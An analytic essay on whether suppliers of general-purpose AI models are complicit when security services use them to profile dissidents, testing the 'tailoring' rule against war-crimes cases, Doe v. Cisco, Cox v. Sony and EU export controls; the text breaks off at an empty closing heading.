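# General-purpose AI in repression and the limits of the tailoring test for supplier complicity

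## The tailoring test and the objection to it

The tailoring test is a rule for judging companies whose customers use their products to do wrong. Under the test, a supplier is complicit if it adapted its product to the wrongful use and too remote to blame if it did not. Technology companies and their critics have both relied on the rule, mostly without naming it, in disputes over equipment that governments use to watch and punish dissidents.

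AI has put the rule under strain. A general-purpose model is an AI model that a company sells or releases for a wide range of tasks, with no single intended use; the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT are familiar cases. A police analyst can buy access to one on the same terms as a student, and can have it read, summarize and sort whatever the analyst pastes in. If the result is a set of files on government critics, nobody at the supplier has adapted anything, so the supplier is in the clear. The objection is that this lets too many suppliers off. In the usual term, the test is under-inclusive: it misses cases that it ought to catch. (An over-inclusive test has the opposite fault, and catches cases that it ought to leave out.)

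### Complicity and the search for a marker

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or at least potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. On their account, people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because they are co-principals who each bear full responsibility for the outcome. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, is less than complicit. Complicity itself comes in degrees, depending for instance on how close the contribution was to the wrong and how often the contributor made it. A company that sells software to a secret police force is usually complicit in this sense, since the police make the arrests and the company supplies some of the means.

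How much blame goes with the contribution is a further matter. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, condenses the pair's 2013 book into a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether it acted voluntarily and what it knew. B is the badness of the main wrong, C is the size and closeness of the contribution, and S is the extent to which the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and bears no blame. A supplier that doesn't want anyone arrested has an S of zero, but the first half of the sum can still be large.

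The formula has no variable for adaptation, but adaptation is evidence about the variables it does have. A company can hardly build a feature for hunting dissidents without knowing what the customer wants, and by building it the company takes on part of the customer's plan. One of Reagle's illustrations goes further. In it, consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, while a researcher who develops a better face-recognition algorithm is a contributor and perhaps a blameless one. Customization in that example separates co-principals from contributors. The tailoring test uses it at a lower threshold, to separate contributors from bystanders, and the objection disputes whether it belongs there.

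People want a marker because a purely causal account of complicity would include even the companies that sell electricity, paper and lunch to a bureau that jails dissidents. Lawyers use the term "neutral business assistance" for ordinary trade that adds to a perpetrator's capacity to commit crimes, such as the legal sale of generic computer technology at market rates. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) explains that international criminal law requires help to have a "substantial effect" on the crime, and that courts judge this case by case with no guiding framework. Hajdin argues that the threshold is very low in practice and that even help that looks trivial can meet it. The uncertainty has encouraged a belief that ordinary sales are not complicity unless the supplier specifically designed the goods for the crime or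 explicitly intended them for it. Hajdin rejects this belief, which is close to the tailoring test, and would have courts weigh the harm of the help against the social value of the trade.

Tailoring has practical advantages as a marker of complicity. A supplier knows before the sale whether it has adapted anything, and investigators can later look for the adaptation in contracts and engineering records. An honest firm can also say definitely whether it tailored its product. Chandler (2008), then general counsel of the network-equipment maker Cisco, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's filtering features were "off the shelf" and the same in every market, and that the same technology blocks virus-ridden websites and political ones. "Off the shelf" means that the supplier has not changed the product for this customer or purpose. Cisco gave the same answer to lawsuits later brought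 by members of the Falun Gong religious movement, and was still giving it in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

Cisco's opponents accepted much of this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, backed the Falun Gong plaintiffs in a brief to the Supreme Court, but wrote that technology companies should not be liable solely because a foreign government misused their products, or solely for misuse beyond their ongoing control. It wanted liability for companies that design technology to target disfavored groups and sell it for that purpose. The two sides disagreed much more about whether Cisco had customized its system than about whether customizing mattered. Still, the word "solely" leaves some room for misuse to count alongside other factors. In an older paper on technology sales, the Electronic Frontier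 Foundation had proposed a different test, asking companies to look at "use and users, not technology descriptions" and to investigate their government customers before selling to them.

### Adaptation and exclusivity

"Tailored" can mean two things. In the adaptation sense, a product is tailored if its supplier added or changed features for the wrongful use. In the exclusivity sense, a product is tailored if it has no substantial other use, whether or not the supplier adapted it. The exclusivity sense comes from American copyright law. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court held that an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy only if it induced the piracy or offered a service "tailored" to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The Court defined such a service as one "not capable of substantial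 or commercially significant noninfringing uses" (quoted in Goldman, *Quick Comments on the SCOTUS Cox v. Sony Ruling*, 2026).

A product can be tailored in one sense but not the other. Suppose a firm rewrites its mapping program so that police can plot the home addresses of strikers. The firm has adapted the program for the police, but it can still plot delivery routes and has many other uses. Or suppose a firm once compiled a register of church members for a tax that the state has since abolished, and the only remaining buyer is a bureau that persecutes the church. Nobody adapted the register for persecution, but it now has no other use.

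The difference between the two senses is large for AI. No general-purpose model can be tailored in the exclusivity sense, because having many uses is what makes it general-purpose. A supplier could retrain its model on police files at a security bureau's request and still not count as having tailored it, provided the model could still write essays and computer code. The adaptation sense would cover that supplier. It is the stricter version of the test for AI and the one worth arguing about, because if it fails to cover suppliers that it should, the exclusivity sense fails to cover them too.

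### Two suppliers

Imagine a security bureau that wants to keep track of people who criticize the government online. It buys from two companies.

The first is a small software firm that the bureau commissions to write a module. The bureau types in a list of names, and the module searches public posts for those names and certain forbidden phrases, then prints a weekly table. The work is simple enough that a clerk could do much of it by hand. The programmers have read the specification and know who is on the list. The module is a purpose-built tool, meaning a product that its supplier designed or adapted for surveillance or policing.

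The second company sells the bureau an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model, under the same contract it has with a chain of dentists. The bureau's analysts paste in posts in four languages and ask for each author's probable city, job, politics and close associates, and who seems to be organizing the others. The model recognizes sarcasm and nicknames that the module misses.

Under the tailoring test, the software firm is complicit and the model company is not. But to anyone who cares mainly about what happens to the dissidents, the model company seems more complicit than the software firm.

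But the two companies in this example may also differ in what they know. The software firm must know what its module is for, or it could not have written it. The model company may not know that this customer differs from the dentists. If it doesn't, it bears little responsibility however good its model is, and the test's result is sensible. So the objection works only if the model company knows, perhaps because its monitoring flagged the account and it chose to keep the customer.

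What the bureau would have done otherwise also matters. Say that its analysts can compile 10 dossiers a day unaided, 40 with the module, 400 with the company's model, and 380 with a rival model that anyone can download. Uplift is how much more a user can do with a tool than without it, so the model's uplift is 390 dossiers a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes Claude, breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth. A product's marginal contribution is how much more the user can do with it than with the best available substitute, which here is only 20 dossiers a day. A contribution is decisive if the wrong would not have happened without it, given the substitutes available. The company's model is therefore decisive at most for the people in those 20 extra dossiers.

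That arithmetic does not settle who is to blame. Reagle reports that Lepora and Goodin also count "potentially essential" contributions, which are necessary in some of the ways a wrong could happen. A back-up assassin makes such a contribution even if the first assassin succeeds. On that view, a supplier is not cleared of blame just because a rival could have taken its place.

The software firm's numbers are a problem for a theory of complicity based only on contribution. With either model on the market, the firm's module adds nothing, yet most people would still blame the firm, presumably because it made the bureau's purpose its own. This is a reason to keep half of the tailoring test, since adapting a product to a wrongful use may well be enough for complicity. The objection is to the other half, which holds that a supplier is not complicit unless it adapts its product to the wrongful use.

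### The objection in steps

The objection can be set out as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The tailoring test excuses any supplier that did not adapt its product to the wrongful use.
2. Unadapted general-purpose models can do the analytic work of repression, such as profiling, sorting and tracking dissidents.
3. They sometimes add more to that work than purpose-built tools do.
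4. A supplier that knowingly makes a large or decisive contribution to a wrong can be complicit without adapting anything.
5. So the test is under-inclusive.

Step 1 follows from the wording of the test, and the relevant evidence is how courts, regulators and companies have stated their rules. If the rules in force already depend on the supplier's knowledge or the customer's identity, the objection applies to a simplified version of the test that few people use.

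Step 2 is a claim about capability. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) made this claim early, as a forecast, warning that general-purpose assistants could become "powerful targeting tools for oppression and control." Researchers can now test it by giving a model the task under controlled conditions and scoring the result. Records of real use can show whether security services find the output useful, and Anthropic has reported several security services that used Claude. Step 3 also requires a comparison with a purpose-built system on similar work, or at least good evidence of what such systems can and cannot do, because a model's high score doesn't show how well a purpose-built system would perform.

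Step 4 is a moral premise, so no experiment can establish it. Its support has to come from arguments and test cases, with some help from the law, where judges have had to decide comparable questions. Its phrase "large or decisive" combines two claims of different strength. Someone might hold that, without adaptation, only decisive contributions create complicity. The main factual issue would then be whether substitutes are available.

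Steps 1 and 4 are enough to show that the test could give a wrong answer in an imaginable case, and step 2 makes general-purpose AI a possible real case. Step 3 is not strictly needed, but it rebuts the reply that the missed cases are trivial because serious repression runs on specialist products anyway. Step 4 is about suppliers that contribute *knowingly*, but steps 2 and 3 do not show that any AI company knows what a given security service is doing with its model. The objection matters in practice only if some companies do know, or would know if they looked, and evidence of that has to come from the suppliers' own monitoring and decisions.

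### Where adaptation happens, and who does it

Whether a model is "unadapted" depends on where one looks, because someone can fit it to a purpose at any of five places.

| Place | What changes | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's basic abilities and habits, which it acquires from a huge body of text and later rounds of correction | The supplier |
| Fine-tuning | A finished model's behavior, through further training on a smaller set of examples | The supplier, a customer using the supplier's tools, or anyone who has a copy of the model |
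| Supplier's configuration | Standing instructions, safety filters, links to databases, exemptions from the usage rules | The supplier |
| User's instructions | Requests, role descriptions, report templates, saved routines | The customer |
| Software the model writes | New programs, some of which run without the model | The customer, who orders and directs the work |

The tailoring test applies most naturally to training, configuration and the supplier's own fine-tuning. A supplier can configure a model for a bureau's needs by removing something as well as by adding it. If it switches off, for one customer, a filter that blocks the profiling of activists, it has changed the product for that customer's purpose even though it has added no feature, and the product is no longer off the shelf.

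The last two rows are user-side tailoring, in which the customer does the adapting, either by instructing the model or by having it write software. Anthropic describes Chinese operators who told Claude to act as a government analyst and fill in official report templates, and a consultant in Mali who had it write the software for a national phone-surveillance platform. The Malian platform was as purpose-built as any vendor's, but a subscriber built it, and Anthropic had designed nothing for that purpose.

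When fitting a product to repression took a team of engineers with access to its inner workings, a product that did the job well was a fair sign that someone at the supplier had tailored it. If a customer can do the fitting in an afternoon with plain-language instructions, the work leaves no trace at the supplier. The finished system may be just as closely tailored as before, but the test misses this because it covers only the supplier's share of the work.

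The supplier's position after the sale also depends on how it provides the model. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can monitor use and cut it off. The supplier may learn what a bureau is doing, and continuing the service after that is a choice. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its supplier cannot control it after release. The supplier decides only once, when it releases the model, before any particular bureau has downloaded it. Later misuse falls under the Electronic Frontier Foundation's exception for things beyond a company's ongoing control. Open-weight models also reduce a hosted supplier's marginal contribution, because a bureau can use them instead. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that the company had seen some actors move to open-source models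 once its safeguards and bans became too much trouble.

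## What courts and export rules have asked of suppliers

War-crimes courts have mostly not applied the tailoring test, although step 1 of the objection assumes that somebody does. Since 1946 they have convicted people who supplied ordinary goods, as long as the supplier knew about the crimes and the goods made a substantial difference to them. They have usually treated tailoring as evidence of what a supplier knew or wanted, and only briefly as something close to a condition of guilt. Tailoring has a larger role in copyright law and export control, which a technology company today is more likely to deal with than a war-crimes court.

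Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a crime. A prosecutor has to prove both an act (the help contributed enough to the crime) and a state of mind (what the helper knew or wanted). A court could make tailoring part of the act, so that help doesn't count unless the supplier fitted it to the crime, or it could treat tailoring as proof that the supplier wanted the crime to happen.

### Gas, money and lists of names

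In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch and two other men over the gassing of civilians in Nazi camps. The law report of the trial, *The Zyklon B Case*, gives its subject as the "complicity of German industrialists" in murder. The court convicted Tesch, who owned the firm that sold the gas, and his second-in-command. Zyklon B was a general commercial product used to kill lice, and selling it would have been legal in another setting. The firm sold large quantities of it to the SS, which ran the camps, and the two men were guilty because they knew that the SS would use it on people.

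The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), a US appeals court ruling that reviews much of the case law on complicit suppliers, contrasts these convictions with an acquittal. Managers of the chemical company I.G. Farben were also tried over the supply of poison gas to German security forces, but the judges acquitted them on that charge because the prosecution had not proved that they knew of the gas's criminal use. Both trials concerned the same delousing agent, so its design can't explain the different verdicts.

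In another trial of the period, judges convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick of giving money to the SS. It seemed immaterial to them whether the SS spent the money on salaries or lethal gas. Money is about as general-purpose as a contribution can be, and nobody can tailor it to a crime.

Together, the cases are strong evidence against the half of the tailoring test that excuses every supplier of an unmodified product, but they don't show that every knowing seller is guilty. Gas killed the victims directly, whereas a model that sorts files is several steps away from an arrest. Courts also have no fixed measure of when help becomes substantial, as Hajdin complains.

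Two other convictions involved finding people, which is closer to the work a security bureau might give an AI model. Waldemar Klingelhoefer, who served with the German units that shot civilians during the war, located and assessed Communist officials and passed on lists of their names. A tribunal at Nuremberg held that this made him an accessory to the killings that followed. Emmanuel Rukundo, a chaplain in the Rwandan army, pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers on at least four occasions during the genocide, and the UN tribunal for Rwanda treated that as substantial help with their abduction and murder. Both men picked out particular victims themselves, which a software supplier doesn't do. But if a hosted model is used to identify likely organizers from a stack of posts, that identification happens on the supplier's own computers, which puts the supplier closer to these two men than a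 seller of filing cabinets would be.

### The dispute over specific direction

International criminal law came closest to a tailoring test in February 2013, when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided the appeal of Momčilo Perišić. As head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, he had overseen military aid to Serb forces in Bosnia, which were fighting a war and also committing atrocities. The appeal judges held that help must be "specifically," not just "in some way," directed toward the crimes. They acquitted Perišić because they regarded the aid as support for the war effort in general.

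This reasoning resembles the tailoring test. An army can use trucks and rifles to fight a war as well as to commit a massacre, and a police force can use a general-purpose model to solve burglaries as well as to persecute people. In both cases, the supplier is not linked to the crime because the customer also has lawful uses for the product.

Specific direction still differs from tailoring, because it concerns the aim of the help rather than the design of the product. A supplier could direct an unmodified product at a crime by offering a security bureau extra capacity on its standard subscription for the week it plans to round up protesters. Tailoring can also occur without direction, as when a firm adapts a records system to local police procedure and the police later use it to persecute a minority. But a company that sells software from another country rarely leaves evidence of direction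 other than customization, marketing or training, so in practice a court that followed *Perišić* would clear almost every supplier of an off-the-shelf model.

Few judges followed *Perišić* in requiring that assistance be specifically directed at the crime. In September 2013, the appeals chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the requirement in the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. The Yugoslavia tribunal itself "unequivocally" rejected it in *Šainović* in January 2014, and confirmed this a year later in *Popović*. The Ninth Circuit concluded that *Perišić* was already an outlier when it was issued, and that tribunals now require only that assistance, of any kind, have a substantial effect on the crime.

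The Taylor judgment is the most useful of these for technology. Taylor supplied rebels in Sierra Leone with arms, satellite phones, a long-range radio and a guesthouse. The rebels used the phones and radio to coordinate operations in which they committed crimes, and used the guesthouse for peace negotiations as well as for moving weapons and money. The judges wrote that "perfectly innocuous items" can assist crimes and that weapons can have lawful uses, so what matters is the actual effect of the help. This comes close to rejecting the tailoring test outright, but Taylor was a head of state who also gave the rebels weapons and military advice, and no court has convicted anyone for supplying the phones alone.

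### Purpose and the apartheid suit against IBM

American courts have argued more about a supplier's state of mind than about what it did, mostly in cases under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law.

Black South Africans used the statute to sue IBM and other companies. The apartheid government had assigned them to ethnic territories called Bantustans and stripped them of South African nationality. The plaintiffs alleged that IBM had developed, in the United States, a machine and a program for producing the identity documents of one such territory, Bophuthatswana, and that the software was "specifically designed to produce identity documents and effectuate denationalization." A federal judge in New York held in 2009 that these allegations, if true, amounted to substantial assistance, because the equipment IBM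 allegedly supplied had produced the records the government needed to take away people's nationality.

The plaintiffs lost this case in 2015, though it should have been an easy win under the tailoring test. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that identity documents were essential to racial separation and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that IBM designed technology for producing them. But the court required *purpose*, and held that the plaintiffs had shown, at most, that IBM knew what its work might facilitate. The judges described what IBM built as a system for collecting "innocuous population data" and found it implausible that the company's purpose was to denationalize anyone.

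The plaintiffs' claim against Ford also failed, even though Ford had allegedly modified cars and trucks to the security forces' specifications, making them faster and stronger than its other models. The court dismissed the claim because a South African subsidiary had assembled and sold the vehicles, and the statute does not apply to conduct that takes place entirely abroad.

The IBM ruling poses a problem for the half of the tailoring test that most people accept, that tailoring a product makes its supplier complicit. A company can build a feature to a customer's specification and want only the fee, even though the feature seems to show the company's purpose. If a court requires purpose in the strict sense, even such a supplier may avoid liability. A supplier of ordinary goods is harder still to hold liable. In 2011 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dismissed claims by victims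 of Iraqi mustard gas against Alcolac, an American company that had sold a chemical used to make it. Under the purpose rule the court applied, proof that Alcolac knew how the chemical would be used would not have been enough, although proof of knowledge had been enough to convict Tesch and his deputy.

The purpose rule comes from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under it, a helper is guilty if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons not to treat this as the general rule of international law. The wording was a compromise between states that wanted a strict intent requirement and the knowledge standard that tribunals had used since the 1940s. The treaty provides that it does not limit other international law. It also defines intent broadly enough to cover a person who is aware that a consequence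 "will occur in the ordinary course of events." This reading makes "purpose" barely distinguishable from knowledge. It is plausible, but the Second and Fourth Circuits had rejected it, and the disagreement was still open when the Cisco case reached the Supreme Court.

### *Doe v. Cisco*

Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that began in China in the early 1990s, sued Cisco in 2011. The movement had an estimated 70 to 100 million followers by 1999, when the Communist Party set out to suppress it. The Party and the police wanted an online surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that could find followers and store their addresses, purchases, contacts and family details. According to the lawsuit, filed by 13 Chinese nationals and one American, Cisco won contracts to design much of the system and then helped to run it. The plaintiffs said that the police used the system to identify them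 or their relatives, who were then detained and in many cases tortured.

The complaint describes features that no ordinary customer would want. Cisco allegedly compiled a library of "signatures," patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong followers, so that the system could pick them out automatically. It allegedly added new signatures in regular software upgrades. It also allegedly connected the signatures to databases that police could open at national, provincial and city level. These databases held a constantly updated "lifetime" profile of each follower, with information from past interrogations. A later addition allegedly detected the picture-filled emails that followers tended to forward. The plaintiffs also said that Cisco trained officers of Office 610, the Party body in charge of the persecution.

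To show Cisco's attitude, the plaintiffs also alleged that brochures at Beijing trade shows advertised the company's services as useful for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong, a Party term for violent campaigns against its enemies, and that an internal presentation listed *douzheng* among the system's main purposes. Cisco denies that it customizes products for repression, as it did before the Senate in 2008. The case ended before any court could hear evidence on the point. Every ruling dealt only with the plaintiffs' allegations, which a judge must take as true when deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit at the start.

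A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014, partly because the complaint did not show that Cisco's help had a substantial effect or that Cisco knew it would contribute to abuses. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision. It held that a company aids a violation of international law if it knowingly gives assistance that has a substantial effect on the violation. A supplier can meet the knowledge requirement if it is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that its help will assist a crime, even if it doesn't know exactly which one. When abuses are common knowledge, a court may infer that the supplier knew of them. The US State Department had reported on the detention and torture of Falun Gong followers every year since 1999, and Cisco's shareholders had brought resolutions about abuses in seven different years.

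In assessing the effect of Cisco's help, the judges relied partly on a former Office 610 agent, who had called the technology the "essential means" of managing information about three of the plaintiffs. They compared the shared databases to Taylor's satellite phones, since both helped officials in different places work together. They also gave Cisco's help more weight because China could not have built such a sophisticated system itself at the time, just as Taylor's help had counted for more because an international embargo was keeping other supplies from the rebels.

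The point about timing resembles marginal contribution, and it is less favorable to the objection than the rest of the ruling. Cisco allegedly supplied something its customer could not get domestically. A company that sells access to a hosted AI model may be supplying a bureau that could download a model nearly as good, in which case its help has less effect. The judges said that the lack of a substitute made the help more significant, but they did not make it a condition of liability.

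Cisco also argued that its tools had lawful uses and therefore could not have a substantial effect on crime. The court cited Zyklon B and Taylor's guesthouse as counterexamples. It accepted that the police had used the Golden Shield for some legitimate law enforcement, but held that this did not make Cisco's contribution to the persecution less substantial.

The court discussed tailoring mainly in a footnote. The judges thought the plaintiffs would probably succeed even under the purpose rule, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its software, training and messaging to the Party's illegal goals and would not have won the contracts otherwise. They therefore treated tailoring as evidence of purpose, which is more than the court required plaintiffs to prove. The court's rule would not excuse a supplier merely because its product was off the shelf. But nearly all the strongest allegations in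 the complaint involve customization, so the case did not test the rule on an unmodified product.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) ended the suit against Cisco and almost all suits like it. The justices held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. The majority reasoned that the statute gives courts jurisdiction but leaves Congress to decide who can sue for what, especially where a case would require an American judge to rule on a foreign government's conduct. In 2004 the Court had allowed judges to recognize a few new claims under the statute. It now ruled out new claims, with exceptions for at most three wrongs familiar in the 18th century: piracy, violations of safe conducts and offenses against ambassadors. Because victims cannot sue under the statute for the underlying violations, the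 majority said, they also cannot sue those who helped commit them.

The American plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, a 1991 law that allows suits against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The justices held, eight to one, that the law does not cover aiding and abetting.

None of this establishes what makes a supplier complicit. The Supreme Court did not decide whether liability requires knowledge or purpose, and it did not say whether a product has to be customized. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Cisco had not disputed before the Court that international law recognizes liability for aiding and abetting. The ruling ended the Ninth Circuit decision's force as precedent but did not address its account of international law. Victims can still look to Congress, foreign courts or non-binding standards such as the UN Guiding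 Principles on Business and Human Rights.

### The copyright rule in *Cox v. Sony*

Three months earlier, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the same Supreme Court justices had adopted something much more like a tailoring test. Cox provided internet service to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices that someone had used a particular Cox connection for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

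On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. Seven of them joined an opinion by Justice Thomas, which limits such liability to providers that intend their service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, for example by advertising its software as a tool for piracy, or that the service is "tailored to" infringement. Continuing to serve customers while knowing that they will infringe is not enough.

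"Tailored" has the exclusivity sense here, so a service counts only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Supreme Court took this definition from its 1984 decision on the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy television programs illegally but also to record a show and watch it later. The Court does not keep entirely to this sense. It writes that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier," which sounds like a point about adaptation, and that its two routes to liability track patent law, where the statute refers to products "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. Still, the Court's explicit definition excludes every general-purpose model.

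The inducement route makes the copyright rule stricter than the tailoring test in one respect. A company that advertised an unmodified model as a way to identify protest organizers would pass the tailoring test, since it had adapted nothing, but could fail the copyright rule because of its advertising. Cisco's alleged trade-show brochures would have been the same kind of evidence.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the two-route limit. She wrote that earlier copyright decisions had left room for other kinds of liability, including aiding and abetting, from the common law, which judges develop case by case. She accepted that aiding and abetting requires intent, but pointed out that the common law sometimes infers intent from knowledge. It treats a person who acts while certain, or nearly certain, of the consequences as if he had wanted them.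 Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it may have aided the shooting, even if he hoped nobody would get hurt.

On this view, Cox was not liable because it didn't know who was infringing. It knew from the notices which connection had carried the pirated music, but a connection can serve a household, a hospital, a university dormitory or even the customers of a smaller internet provider. Sotomayor compared Cox to the gun manufacturers that Mexico had unsuccessfully sued over cartel violence. Those manufacturers knew that some dealers were selling to the cartels but, as far as Mexico's complaint showed, didn't know which ones.

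Unlike Cox, a hosted AI supplier could know who is acting and against whom, because it could know that an account belongs to a security bureau and read the bureau's requests for files on named critics. Sotomayor's reason for clearing Cox would not clear a supplier with that knowledge. The majority's reason would, because its rule disregards what the supplier knows. The choice between the two opinions therefore matters much more for AI than it did for Cox.

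It is unclear whether a copyright rule should apply in human-rights cases. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected an established copyright standard of "knowledge plus material contribution." The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar standard from the war-crimes tribunals. If the Court's reasons for rejecting the copyright standard were not specific to copyright, they would count against the war-crimes standard too.

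In both *Cox* and *Cisco*, the majority relied on a 1994 securities case for the idea that Congress says so when it wants helpers to be liable. Basing liability on knowledge alone also raises a practical worry for any widely used service. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) notes that the electric company makes infringement possible too. If knowledge were enough, every utility that received a complaint would have to police its customers, and a cautious one would cut off innocent people. Similarly, an AI supplier that feared liability for all known misuse might refuse service to whole countries, including the journalists and lawyers there who use its model against the government.

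The reasons against carrying the rule over seem stronger. The majority was interpreting earlier decisions on the Copyright Act and was "loath to expand" liability beyond them. It did not claim to describe complicity in general, and international law draws on different sources. The facts also differ, since Cox sold connections to millions of households whose members it could not tell apart, whereas a company that contracts with a security bureau has one customer with a public record. Closing a bureau's account may hamper some honest police work, but it has few side effects like those of cutting off a whole family because one member downloads music. People whom a state has tortured can rarely sue it, while music owners can at least sue the people who copy their songs, even if it does them little good. A rule that lets some known piracy continue costs the owners money, but the equivalent rule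 for surveillance would let a company keep serving a bureau that it knows is using the service to choose whom to torture.

### The two suppliers under each rule

The security bureau from the earlier example shows how much these rules differ. It bought a simple name-search module from a software firm and an ordinary subscription from a model company. Suppose it then detains without charge many of the people it profiles, and both suppliers know this and continue to provide support. The table applies each rule as if it governed both suppliers.

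| Rule | Software firm | Model company |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring test | Complicit | Not complicit |
| Knowing assistance with substantial effect | Liable only if the module makes a substantial difference, which is doubtful when a clerk could do much of the work | Probably liable |
| Specific direction | Probably liable, because it built the module for this purpose | Probably not liable while the bureau also does lawful work |
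| Purpose in the strict sense | Uncertain, since IBM escaped on similar allegations | Probably not liable |
| Inducement, or no substantial lawful use | Perhaps not liable, because a name search has many lawful uses | Not liable unless it promoted the model for persecution |

The war-crimes rule can reverse the result of the tailoring test. It covers the model company, whose product contributes most to the repression, but may excuse the software firm, which wrote its product to order. Covering the model company would meet the objection, and tribunals have applied the rule for decades. Excusing the software firm is less attractive, and suggests that a rule based on effect alone would miss something that the tailoring test catches. The copyright rule might excuse both companies.

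### Export control

Export rules apply before a sale, so they must specify what a company needs permission to ship. They usually do this by listing products, and the lists leave gaps. After Chinese troops killed demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States stopped licensing exports of crime-control equipment to China, but exporters needed no license for computer networking products. Cisco argued that it could rely on this omission. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that rules which don't regulate a product can't shield its sale from other law. Under that holding, an exporter can comply with every licensing rule and still be complicit.

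The European Union has tried to fill such gaps with a broader category, cyber-surveillance items. Regulation 2021/821, which governs exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military or security uses), defines this category as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these, such as certain interception equipment, are on the regulation's list and always need an export license.

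Article 5 is a catch-all clause for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. An exporter needs a license for such an item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns from its own checks that the item is intended for such uses, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a license.

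The clause applies only to products that already meet the definition, including the words "specially designed." The exporter's knowledge of the customer's intentions matters only if the product meets this tailoring requirement. An exporter that knows exactly what a bureau plans therefore has no duty under Article 5 if its product was designed for something else.

The clause's scope depends on the meaning of "specially designed." The European Commission explained in October 2024 guidance that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose in developing and designing the product, though it need not be the product's only possible use. This test is broader than the exclusivity sense of tailoring in *Cox*, because a product with many lawful uses can still have surveillance as its main purpose. It is also narrower than the adaptation sense, because adding one surveillance feature to a general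 product would not obviously change the product's main purpose. Under the guidance, face recognition does not automatically meet the definition, since it has many uses, and exporters have to look at how a particular product was designed.

An unmodified general-purpose model fits most of the definition, since it can analyze data from telecommunication systems without the knowledge of the people in the data. But covert surveillance was not the main purpose of its design, so it almost certainly falls outside Article 5, however well it performs such analysis. A version that the supplier had retrained on intercepted messages for a police customer might fall inside. So might a monitoring product that another firm builds around a general model, but then that firm, not the model's supplier, would need to notify the authorities or get a license. If the police write the monitoring software themselves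 with the model's help, nobody exports a cyber-surveillance item. When a model is hosted, the software stays on the supplier's computers, and it is not settled when remote access counts as an export.

Article 9 of the same regulation gives European governments a way around the definition. It allows a member state to require a license for unlisted dual-use items on human-rights grounds, whether or not they were specially designed for surveillance. A government could try to use that power to control the export of a general-purpose model to a particular police force, but it would first have to show that the model is a dual-use item.

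## Philosophical arguments for and against the test

Courts have mostly used tailoring as evidence, but adapting a product to a wrong might itself be what makes a supplier complicit. The difference matters for AI because, if tailoring is only evidence, other evidence can show that a supplier is complicit even if it has never adapted anything.

One way to judge whether tailoring matters morally is to compare two cases that differ only in tailoring. Suppose a security bureau wants a program that searches public posts for certain names. A contractor offers to write one from scratch. A news-software company offers a copy of an identical program that it wrote to help newspapers follow what politicians say. Both suppliers know that the bureau will use the program to arrest critics. The contractor's conduct may be somewhat worse, since its programmers would spend weeks working out how to give the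 bureau what it wants. But it is hard to believe that the news-software company would do nothing wrong by supplying the same program with the same knowledge.

Suppose the bureau tells the contractor that the names belong to missing children, and the contractor has no way to learn that this is a lie. The contractor fits its program to the bureau's needs just as closely as before, but it isn't to blame. So tailoring doesn't seem to be enough for blame when the supplier lacks knowledge, and a supplier that has knowledge may be to blame even without tailoring. Whether these judgments are right depends on what complicity is, and philosophers disagree about that.

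### Participation, causation and knowledge

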